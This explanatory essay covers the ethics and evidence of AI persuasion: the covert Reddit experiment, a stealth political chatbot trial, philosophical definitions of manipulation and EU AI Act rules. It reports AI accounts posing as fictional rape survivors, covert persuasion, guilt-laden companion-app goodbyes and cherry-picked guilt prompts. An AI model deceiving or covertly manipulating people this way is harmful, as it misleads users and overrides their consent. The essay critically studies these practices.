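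A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change. It is easy to give and records what a person wrote in the thread, not what they thought a week later. A poster might award one out of sympathy for a stranger who has just described being raped.

### How the experiment came out

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them as a "disclosure step" in the approved study. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and waited for the university's answer before telling members on 26 April. They wanted a public apology, a review of how the study had gained approval, and a rule that researchers must get moderators' permission before experimenting on a forum's users. They also asked the university to prevent publication.

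The university replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with online communities before future experiments. But it said it had no legal power to block publication, and argued that blocking it would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal.

Reddit responded more harshly, calling the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025). According to 404 Media, it also began issuing "formal legal demands" against the researchers. The accounts the moderators had listed were soon suspended.

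### The researchers' defence

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended their decision. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes their defence at length. They argued that the question mattered greatly to society, that people on this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

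This argument has some merit, because good evidence from outside the laboratory was scarce and people probably respond differently to a comment labelled as AI. The moderators countered that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving anybody who hadn't agreed. That method avoids the ethical problem, but it can't answer quite the same question, because the people in the old threads never see the new comments and so can't change their minds in response.

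However, people who ask for counterarguments have not asked for false testimony. A survivor's account gives readers a reason to believe something only if the survivor exists. One reader of Retraction Watch's article defended the researchers by arguing that only the words matter, not who wrote them, which may be true of an argument about sentencing but not of a personal account. The researchers could have tested AI arguments without inventing witnesses, and their review of each comment should have caught the false accounts.

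The need for secrecy also doesn't explain why the researchers didn't ask the moderators for permission. Another reader cited the ethicist Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without hearing the details. The researchers could have asked members whether they would accept some unannounced experiments, or set up a separate forum for people who did. The moderators said they would have refused permission for this study, though they had helped other researchers who approached them first. The likelihood of a refusal gave the researchers a reason to run the study elsewhere, but it didn't justify failing to ask.

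### Why telling people afterwards is not enough

Persuasion researchers often withhold something from participants and explain it at the end in a debriefing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, for example, participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, but they had all given informed consent to take part in a study. The 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues began with a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model, and ended with a debriefing.

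People who have consented in this way know somebody is studying them, even if they don't know exactly how. They can leave, decline to discuss something painful, or be more suspicious of what they hear. The Reddit users had none of these choices, and an explanation afterwards would have come too late to provide them.

A debriefing also can't undo everything. Someone who comforted the supposed rape survivor, or replied by describing their own assault, can't take that back. In the petition experiments, signers' details had reached real campaigns before the researchers debriefed the signers, although these people, unlike the Reddit users, had agreed to be in a study.

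A debriefing may also miss the many people who read a forum without commenting. Someone who read one of the invented stories in February might never have seen the announcement in April, and the researchers could not have compiled a list of such readers.

Finally, some of the harm fell on the forum as a whole. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Telling each poster the truth doesn't restore that trust, and may weaken it further by confirming that members have reason to be suspicious.

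Ethics committees sometimes waive consent when a study poses very little risk and would otherwise be impossible. The university's view that the risks were minimal could support a waiver for plain, truthful arguments, but it is much less convincing for profiling people and telling them false stories about rape. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was "low risk" and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

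### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by randomly assigning 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against each participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

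| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 1,050 people, and a difference of 0.034 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation that ignores people's starting views, the true effect might be as high as 0.12, only a third of the open conversation's effect.

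Kalla tested both open and covert persuasion in the same trial. The open conversation changed some people's minds about the policy, so the null result for the stealth chatbot does not mean that nobody changes their mind about it.

Timing may explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had probably had less time to fade, while some of the hidden arguments would have been weeks old. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded by as much, it would still be around 0.14 standard deviations, about four times the effect of the hidden arguments.

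Openness itself probably didn't help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. The open conversation more likely did better because it stayed on one subject throughout. The stealth chatbot had to fit its case into conversations about something else, and pushing harder would have revealed that it was trying to persuade.

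### How often the subject came up

How much persuasion each person received depended on what they chose to discuss. Someone who used the stealth chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might never have seen an argument about economic policy, but would still have counted towards the group's average.

The small average effect of 0.034 has two possible explanations. Hidden arguments may have worked as well as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, but reached only about one person in eleven (0.034 / 0.36 ≈ 0.09). Alternatively, everyone may have encountered several arguments, each with a very weak effect. The headline figures fit either explanation, or a mixture of the two.

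If the stealth chatbot failed only because people rarely mentioned economic policy, its failure is weak evidence about a fitness app or a bank's adviser, where the relevant subject comes up in nearly every conversation. The reason for the failure matters less to a political party that wants to influence people through a general-purpose chatbot, since it would be disappointed either way.

The trial also measured attitudes to a single policy, not behaviour. In the petition experiments, changes in opinion were a poor guide to who signed, so a chatbot could affect what people do without changing their views. Kalla's chatbot also always argued against what people already thought. Encouraging them to act on a view they already hold may be easier, as it was with the petitions.

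Consent is also difficult here, because persuasion is no longer covert once people have read a full description of it. At most, participants could have agreed beforehand to use a chatbot for research without being told its full purpose. Even that would be more than the Reddit users agreed to. A useful debriefing would have to name the policy and say whether the arguments were for or against it, since people can hardly reconsider remarks they never recognized as persuasion.

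### What paid experiments leave out

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Researchers can in effect force participants into one, as in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which both required participants to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds before continuing.

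Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure" and note that most research on AI persuasion relies on it. Their experiment examined how 1,800 people in Britain and the United States judge such outreach. The paper's title refers to penalties for both persuasion and AI, which a campaign would have to weigh against any votes it gained.

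Outside a study, only a small share of people may start the conversation, as in the earlier example of the charity's website. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That saving is modest, given that the software can write almost without limit.

### Where the missing effects might be

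Writers who accept the laboratory results disagree about why similar effects are so hard to find elsewhere. In September 2026, Simon blamed the difficulty of getting attention. In November, Tadepalli concluded that persuasion in studies does not carry over into the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a similar view but is less certain, and argues that AI's persuasive abilities are harder to measure than its skill at mathematics or cybersecurity.

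Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the 2026 American midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this but lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by around four points.

This is weak evidence about chatbots because the AI was used to make advertisements, while the large laboratory effects came from conversations. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a half-point AI effect in the other direction.

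Campaign text messages are a closer match. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If each long conversation had the same effect as Kalla's open conversation, the campaign would change 36 to 71 minds. However, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using these messages to hear from more voters and only sometimes to change their views.

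Slow adoption could explain some of the missing effects, since only a few campaigns used chatbots for text canvassing. If that is the main reason, effects should grow as more campaigns buy the software. But slow adoption can't explain Kalla's result, because the participants in that study already had the persuasive chatbot.

Competing messages may also matter. A laboratory participant usually hears one side and answers the questionnaire straight away, while a voter also hears from friends, newspapers and the rival campaign. If two parties used equally good chatbots, each might win over many people without changing the overall result, and an analyst looking only at vote totals would miss the effect.

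Poor detection is harder to rule out. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. Some replied to their own posts because no one else was replying. But a company can report only the operations it catches, which may well be the clumsy ones, and the report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. On r/changemyview, Reddit had removed some of the Zurich accounts, but the moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them.

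Attention seems to be the best-supported explanation. It explains the low reply rate to campaign texts, and may explain Kalla's result if people seldom mentioned the policy. Tadepalli adds that people willing to take part in such studies probably don't hold their views very strongly.

Persuasion may require less of people's attention than the studies imply. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations meant to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. A version of the AI that wrote about half as much (588 words per conversation instead of 1,226) was not detectably less effective, though people still had to read and answer what it wrote.

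If attention is the obstacle, persuasion should work best where people are already paying attention. Members of r/changemyview had asked for arguments, so the Zurich accounts didn't have to win their interest, which may partly explain their reported success. People also willingly pay attention to companion apps, health coaches and shopping assistants. Few field experiments have tested hidden persuasion in such products, and results from political persuasion can't substitute for them.

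## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

How well an influence works doesn't determine whether it is manipulative. Kalla's stealth chatbot changed hardly anyone's mind, but someone who discovered that it had been arguing with them for eight weeks could still object. Manipulation, in the broad sense used so far, bypasses, exploits or misleads a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about which of these is essential. Induced hypocrisy is hard to classify because it can be entirely truthful and still be intended to make people uncomfortable.

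### One conversation with three operators

Suppose Maya, the water company's customer from the earlier example, has the same short exchange with a chatbot in three settings. Each time, the chatbot asks whether people in her area should be saving water, and she says yes. It then asks about a recent shower that was longer than necessary, and she remembers one that lasted 15 minutes.

In the first version, Maya asks an assistant to help her use less water. The assistant explains that it will get her to state her view on saving water and then recall a time she didn't live up to it, because the contrast can make people uncomfortable enough to change.

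In the second case, a river charity runs the chatbot. The chatbot says nothing false, but it doesn't say why it is asking questions, and Maya thinks she is taking a survey. The swimmers at Santa Cruz were in a similar position.

In the third case, the chatbot belongs to a company that sells a £60 shower head. It tells Maya that her showers make her one of the most wasteful people in town, although it knows about only one of her showers, and then offers her the shower head.

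### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on somebody's decisions. Coercion is usually worse than persuasion, but both happen in the open. Someone robbed at gunpoint knows why they are handing over their wallet. People who have been manipulated don't fully understand why they acted as they did, so their choice is only partly their own.

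On this account, even true information that serves a person's own goals can be manipulative. Susser and colleagues imagine a martini lover who worries about gaining weight. Friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, and the drinker decides to stay sober. This counts as manipulation, but openly parading martinis in front of the drinker does not, because the drinker can see what the friends are doing.

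Guilt trips seem manipulative, even though they are often obvious. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, describes Janice, whose father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, although nothing about his tactic is hidden. Klenk also points out an odd consequence of defining manipulation as hidden influence. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's ploy, it no longer counts as manipulation, so whether the salesman is manipulative depends on how alert the buyer is.

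Susser and colleagues can answer the second point because they distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. The salesman is guilty of a manipulative practice whether or not he succeeds. They deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. In their view, either the person could not resist, which makes it coercion, or she could have resisted and gave in to a bad reason. This is consistent, but it describes Janice poorly, because her guilt made one choice much harder without making it impossible.

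It can also be unclear what has to be hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues think not, since smokers can tell roughly why the pictures are there. An influence is hidden when people's reasonable assumptions about it are wrong, as they would be if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers.

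### Too little reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) counts an action as manipulative when it doesn't "sufficiently engage" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose, whether or not the action is hidden. Manipulation in this sense fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and it may lead them to choices that benefit the manipulator instead of themselves. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein says AI and social media are reasons to rethink manipulation, since they can hold people's attention for hours and get them to spend money.

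The difficulty is the word "sufficiently". Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation might be justified to rescue a kidnapping victim. Susser and colleagues reply that, if it was justified, the rescuer presumably engaged the kidnapper's capacity for reflection as much as the kidnapper was due, so under the definition the kidnapper was not manipulated. Sunstein's *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), a reply to earlier critics, suggests a solution by treating what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it is justified as separate questions. "Sufficiently" would then have to mean enough for a reflective choice, whether or not the person deserved one.

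Barnhill (2016) raises a different doubt, arguing that some responses are appropriate even though they are unreflective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a candidate who dresses well for an interview. The clothes give the interviewer little rational evidence about what the candidate is like at work, but hardly anyone would call this manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, Sunstein's more recent position is that the everyday concept of manipulation may be too untidy to define exactly, and that an approximate definition is good enough for deciding which kinds to regulate.

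### Faulty beliefs and feelings

In *Manipulative Actions*, Robert Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to each. On his account, a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation.

On this account, the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own. Janice's father sincerely thinks she ought to feel very guilty, so he doesn't count as manipulating her, even if he is mistaken. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which it matters whether her guilt really is excessive. An objective standard is easier to apply to chatbots because it is hard to say how much guilt a language model regards as appropriate.

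Pressure is a problem for this account. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." The threat can work without giving her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's newer version, published in 2025, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. For pressure, the mistake is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. That fits a parent who gives in to nagging and buys a phone they think their child shouldn't have, but it fits the wife less well, since she may judge it best to eat a bad meal to keep her husband safe.

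Klenk's other counterexample is a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. The voters end up with reasonable beliefs, so Noggle's original account doesn't classify this as manipulation. A defender of the account could accept this and say that the politician is insincere but not manipulative.

### Indifference to reasons

In Klenk's view, manipulators want a certain effect and don't choose their method for how well it shows the other person reasons to act. Klenk first called this carelessness but dropped the word because many manipulators plan very carefully. They are indifferent to whether the other person comes to see a reason for acting.

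For Susser and colleagues, manipulation requires someone to have hidden the influence on purpose, and for Noggle it requires an attempt. Klenk's (2024) account in *Rethinking Manipulation* is easier to apply to software because it looks at a system's function and what explains its choices. For example, a video site's recommendations serve to keep people watching, and the system selects them without regard to whether the viewer has a reason to watch.

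On Klenk's view, it was manipulative for Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbot to send whichever draft had the largest predicted effect on opinion, even if every word of the draft was true. The same goes for a companion app whose maker keeps whichever goodbye message holds users longest.

An obvious objection to Klenk's account is that far too much influence would count as manipulation. Parents who coax a toddler into a coat without explaining the weather would be manipulating the child. Klenk accepts this and suspects that manipulating small children is often permissible, because the word is meant to classify an influence without condemning it. Klenk also admits that it remains hard to avoid calling too many generative AI systems manipulative. The position is coherent, but people usually call a chatbot manipulative because they think somebody has done something wrong, and on Klenk's account,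 showing wrongdoing would need a separate argument.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues wrote for developers, who need to judge a model's output without settling questions of intent. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to influence people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that probably makes their decision-making worse. They distinguish harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Honest advice to count calories involves no harmful process, but following it could still harm somebody who is already underweight.

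They also rank persuasive mechanisms by risk of process harm. Deception, lack of transparency and strategies such as gaslighting rank highest, building rapport is in the middle, and personalisation ranks lowest, since fitting an argument to a person's concerns can be part of giving them good reasons.

However, a list of tactics doesn't show whether guilt is deserved. El-Sayed and colleagues put guilt appeals among the high-risk strategies, but a friend who sees a driver texting at the wheel and says "You could have killed someone" is appealing to guilt with good reason. The researchers accept that emotions belong in sound reasoning, and they offer the ranking only as a guide to which mechanisms developers should tackle first. Their definition partly addresses the problem by also requiring that the output be likely to damage the person's decision-making, but someone still has to judge whether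 the guilt fits what the person did.

### How the accounts judge Maya's three conversations

Each cell in the table gives a verdict on whether the conversation is manipulative. The verdicts are inferences from these writers' definitions, because none of them discusses Maya's case.

| Account | Maya asked for it | The charity doesn't say why it asks | The seller exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes, if the silence is deliberate and affects her decision | Yes |
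| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Faulty beliefs or feelings (Noggle) | No, if her guilt fits the lapse | Only if the charity wants her to mistake its purpose | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Depends on why the assistant uses these questions | Depends on why the charity uses these questions | Yes |
| Process harm (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

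The accounts agree most about the seller, which gives Maya a false belief and more guilt than one shower warrants. Sunstein's definition fits slightly awkwardly even here, because Maya might think carefully about the purchase while starting from a false claim. If the seller had mentioned only the one real shower and said plainly that it was trying to sell her something, its influence would not count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account.

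Only Klenk's account leaves open whether the assistant manipulates Maya when she has asked for help. Under this account, the assistant isn't manipulating her if it asks about her lapse because the answer shows her a reason to change. But if its developer tested fifty scripts and kept this one purely because it cut water use most, the assistant is manipulating her, even though she knows how the script works. Many people will find this conclusion too harsh, since she gets the same questions and the same explanation in both cases.

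The accounts differ on whether the charity's version is manipulative. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Minnesota tried to get more residents to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% did. The information was true, but they consider the message plausibly manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden. On Sunstein's definition, the charity can say in its defence that it made Maya reflect on her own behaviour, though she had no chance to reflect on why a stranger wanted her to do so.

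The charity could avoid most of this dispute by adding one sentence: "We're asking because we hope it will make you want to use less water." That would remove the objections about hiddenness and transparency, and Maya could no longer mistake the chat for a survey. If the charity left the sentence out because fewer people would save water after reading it, it would be relying on their ignorance, which is what Susser and colleagues object to.

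Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a single definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Barnhill's later suggestion that applied ethicists should identify the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. For induced hypocrisy, the features to examine are which memories people are asked to recall, the discomfort the technique creates and whether it depends on secrecy.

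### The case for and against induced hypocrisy

Defenders of the method can say that it gives people no new values and no false information. Maya already thinks people should save water, and she did spend fifteen minutes in the shower. The gap between her belief and her behaviour gives her a reason to change, and the conversation helps her see it. El-Sayed and colleagues count offering arguments for flying less to someone who wants a smaller carbon footprint as rational persuasion, and Maya's case is not very different.

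The discomfort can also be defended, because moral argument often works through feeling, as when a parent asks a child to imagine being the one who was pushed. If Maya has fallen short of her own standards, a little guilt is an accurate response. If a chatbot talked her out of it, like the flattering ones described earlier, she would arguably be left with a less accurate view of what she did.

However, the chatbot doesn't ask about a fair sample of her behaviour. Suppose she showered for five minutes on six days last week and fifteen on the seventh. Her average was under six and a half minutes, but the chatbot asked only about the longest shower. What she recalls is true, but she may still come away with too low an opinion of herself. On Noggle's account, this would be misdirected attention, and El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the ways to tilt a choice.

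A defender might reply that any question brings some memories to mind and leaves out others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a passenger in a crowded subway car, who can't help bumping into people but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. It would be fairer for the chatbot to ask about the whole week, but this might weaken the method, because in the study by Bosone and colleagues, people who recalled their successes were more inclined to think they had already done enough.

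A second objection concerns the endorsement, the message that the water company's assistant asked Maya to write for the public noticeboard. The message made it more embarrassing for her not to save water, but gave her no new reason to save it. Some philosophers count this sort of pressure as manipulation when it falls short of coercion. An early example, from Faden, Beauchamp and King, is a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise.

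People sometimes use public promises to bind themselves, such as by telling friends they have given up smoking, and this isn't manipulative because they know what the promise is for. The water company's assistant came close to this standard. It was open about its aim and the likely discomfort, but it didn't tell Maya that the noticeboard was there partly to make her feel bound by her own words. A company can fairly provoke discomfort if the customer knows it is doing so and can decline, and if the discomfort is in proportion to the lapse.

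The most serious objection is that the method may work only while people don't know its purpose. The best-known evidence for the method comes from the condom and shower experiments, whose participants didn't know what the researchers were testing. The philosopher Alan Strudler considers an influence manipulative if it has its effect only because the person is unaware of how it works. If an explanation made the effect disappear, this would suggest that the effect had depended on ignorance, since the gap between Maya's standard and her shower would be just as real as before.

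Researchers could test whether induced hypocrisy survives disclosure by explaining the whole method to half of their participants and comparing how much water each half used. If most of the saving remained, the strongest objection to the method would fail. A weaker effect would prove less, because disclosing persuasive intent has also made other chatbots less persuasive, and people can discount a good argument because they distrust whoever is making it. Until somebody runs the test, an operator who uses induced hypocrisy openly can't assume it will get the results that earlier researchers got without disclosing it.

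### Good outcomes and later approval

Saving water in a drought is a good outcome, and few philosophers think manipulation is wrong regardless of the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A common view is that manipulation always counts against an action but that something more important can outweigh it. Even then, the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work as well.

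That condition is hard for the charity to meet. Shorter showers matter, but no life depends on Maya taking them, and the charity has honest alternatives. It could tell her how full the reservoir is or, as in the Beijing dormitory trial, suggest practical ways to save water. A worse drought would make saving water more important, but it would also give the charity a stronger argument to make openly.

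People object to being manipulated even for their own good, so harm can't be the only thing that makes manipulation wrong. Susser and colleagues explain the objection through autonomy, which they take to require the ability to deliberate and to endorse one's reasons as one's own. A hidden influence interferes with both, because people can't weigh something they don't know about or endorse a decision that somebody else arranged. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better.

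Manipulation doesn't always undermine autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation, in courtship for example, is harmless or even valuable. Manipulation can also protect a choice someone has already made. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. This seems justified, though an honest way to help would have been better. The case for manipulating Maya is much weaker. She has said that people should save water, but she hasn't decided to change her showers and asked others to hold her to it.

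But if Maya is pleased a month later and tells the charity so, her approval is some evidence that she is no worse off. It is poor evidence that the charity treated her fairly, because she may approve of her lower bill without knowing how the charity brought it about. The advisers with hidden aims that Sabour and colleagues tested also got high ratings.

The method could also have produced her approval. Dissonance theory predicts that someone who has made an effort to change will find reasons to value the change. A charity that surveys only the people who stayed in touch won't hear from those who felt tricked and left. A better test would be to tell Maya what the charity did and why, then ask whether she minds. Even if she sincerely didn't mind, that wouldn't count as consent, because she never had the chance to refuse beforehand.

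### What valid consent would need

Consent has to come before the influence, and the operator can't get it by manipulation. To consent, a user would need at least to know the aim and the method, be able to opt out, and have the capacity to decide.

Maya knows the aim only if she knows what the chatbot is designed to get her to do and who gains if she does it. "Helping you think about water" is too vague a description if the operator sells shower heads. Knowing that she is talking to an AI is not enough either, because an AI can serve her interests or somebody else's.

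A rough but correct understanding of the method should be enough, as with the cigarette warnings, so she doesn't need a lecture on dissonance theory. An assistant could say, "I'll ask what you think people should do, and then about a time you didn't do it. Noticing the difference can be uncomfortable, and the discomfort is meant to help you change." If the method includes a public statement, the assistant should add that the statement is meant to make her feel committed.

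A way out has to be usable in practice. Maya should be able to skip the question about her lapse and keep the rest of the service. A button marked "I don't care about the reservoir" would technically let her leave, but it would make her feel guiltier for leaving. She also needs to be able to take down her noticeboard message and delete what she confessed, since otherwise they could keep influencing her after she ends the chat.

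Capacity depends on the person and the moment. Most adults can decide whether to talk about their showers. A child may not understand the purpose of a friendly chatbot's request for a promise, and somebody with severe depression may be unable to stop guilt about one act from becoming a judgement on their whole character. El-Sayed and colleagues note that age, mental health and the timing of a message can affect how open people are to persuasion. A chatbot often can't identify who is using it, which is a good reason to keep the guilt mild and stop at the first sign of distress, even with users who have agreed to everything.

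### Whether agreeing to a goal covers the technique

People who download an app usually agree to a goal, such as drinking less or saving money, and the developer decides how to get them there. Nobody can approve every sentence in advance, so agreeing to a goal must cover some techniques. Someone who asks for help using less water, for example, has little reason to object when the assistant reminds them about it.

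A user who agrees to a goal has not agreed to every method that works. Someone who hires a fitness coach has agreed to be pushed, but not to be shamed about their body. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a relationship, and those terms differ between a coach, a charity and a shop. By this standard, agreeing to a goal covers the methods a reasonable person would expect from that kind of helper. These would normally include reminders, tips and direct questions, but not techniques that depend on the user failing to recognise them or that cause more distress than the user had reason to expect.

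Most people who ask for help with their water bill would not expect induced hypocrisy, so the assistant should ask separately for permission to use it, which takes only a sentence or two. Maya could also agree to some surprise, for example by telling the assistant to bring up her lapses without warning whenever it thinks she is slipping. She would not know when the next reminder was coming, but she would recognise it and know why she was getting it.

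Such permission should cover only the goal Maya had in mind. If the assistant began using her lapses to sell her a shower head, or to get her to sign a petition about the reservoir, it would need to ask again. The permission should also be limited in time, because she agreed to feel uncomfortable about long showers during a drought and may see no reason to keep feeling that way once the reservoir is full.

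## Laws, company rules and safeguards

Asking Maya's permission for each technique is an ethical standard, and the law requires much less. The EU bans manipulation by AI only when it is likely to cause significant harm. It also requires providers to tell people they are talking to an AI, but usually not what the AI is trying to get them to do. American states have focused on companion apps, especially those children use. AI companies' written rules go further, but their models don't always follow them.

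### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulation and deception of anyone, and Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* reports that both prohibitions were already in force when the EU amended the Act in July 2026, and that the amendments added bans on other subjects, such as non-consensual intimate material.

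The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, formally adopted in July 2025, break each prohibition into elements. An AI system breaches point (a) only if all of its elements are present. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators will probably follow them.

The prohibition applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. A chatbot might have learned the tactic from its training data or from people rating manipulative replies highly. The prohibition also covers influence that people notice but can't resist.

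The technique must also materially distort a person's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made. To make an informed decision, people need some understanding of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI may affect their behaviour.

Finally, the resulting behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Point (b) has the same harm requirement but does not require an impaired decision, because children and other vulnerable people are already less able to protect themselves.

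Lawful persuasion falls outside the ban on manipulation. The European Commission describes it as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's freedom to weigh the information and decide. It can appeal to emotion as well as reason. Consent also matters, so a language-learning app may use subliminal techniques if it explains them and users freely agree. By contrast, a shop that secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy is manipulating them.

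Much of the persuasion in the experiments would not meet this description. The petition chatbots, for example, hid their purpose. But a system can fall short of lawful persuasion without being illegal. The guidelines allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Unlike the language app example, this one does not mention consent. Susser and colleagues would object to the hidden influence whatever its benefits, whereas under EU law its legality depends on the harm it causes.

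### A hypocrisy prompt and a guilt-laden goodbye

The table applies these elements to two cases. In the first, the river charity asks Maya about her long shower without saying why. In the second, a companion app answers goodbyes with messages like "Please don't leave, I need you!" The verdicts are inferences from the guidelines, not rulings.

| Element | The charity's questions | The app's goodbyes |
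|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Arguable, because the charity conceals its purpose | Probably, even if nobody designed the replies |
| Distorted behaviour | Possibly, if she takes shorter showers as a result | Slight after one goodbye, greater if it happens every night |
| Impaired decision | Arguable, because she doesn't know what the questions are meant to do | Arguable for adults, not required for children under point (b) |
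| Significant harm | No | Unlikely from one goodbye, possible if users become dependent |

The ban does not apply to the charity because shorter showers and a little guilt do no serious harm. The same method could be illegal if a fitness app used it on a user with an eating disorder, getting her to endorse self-discipline and then recall the meals that broke her diet. The European Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water. The ban would apply if serious health problems were a foreseeable result and the provider had not taken proper precautions, even if it never intended the harm.

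The seller who exaggerated Maya's wastefulness would probably escape the AI Act too, because £60 is a small loss. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits this case better. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that could lead an average consumer to a purchase they would not otherwise make, and it does not require significant harm. It can also cover accurate information that a business presents misleadingly, which would help customers like Daniel, whose bank's chatbot left out the withdrawal fee. But the directive applies to businesses dealing with consumers, so it would rarely cover a campaign that collects signatures.

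A single goodbye is also a weak case, because the emotional-neglect reply in the farewell study kept people for about 26 seconds longer than a neutral one. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up over time, so repetition makes the case stronger. One of their examples is a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, which could contribute to suicide. To prove this sort of harm, a regulator would want months of evidence about users, which a 15-minute experiment can't provide.

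Children have more protection. The guidelines describe human-like systems that manipulate how long children spend with them and foster unhealthy attachments. Under point (b), a regulator would not have to show that a child's decision was impaired. Loneliness alone does not bring adults under point (b), because the Commission doesn't count something anybody can experience as a specific social or economic situation. A case based on loneliness would have to rest on point (a).

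### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The only grace period, which ended on 2 December, was for older systems to start marking AI-generated content in machine-readable form.

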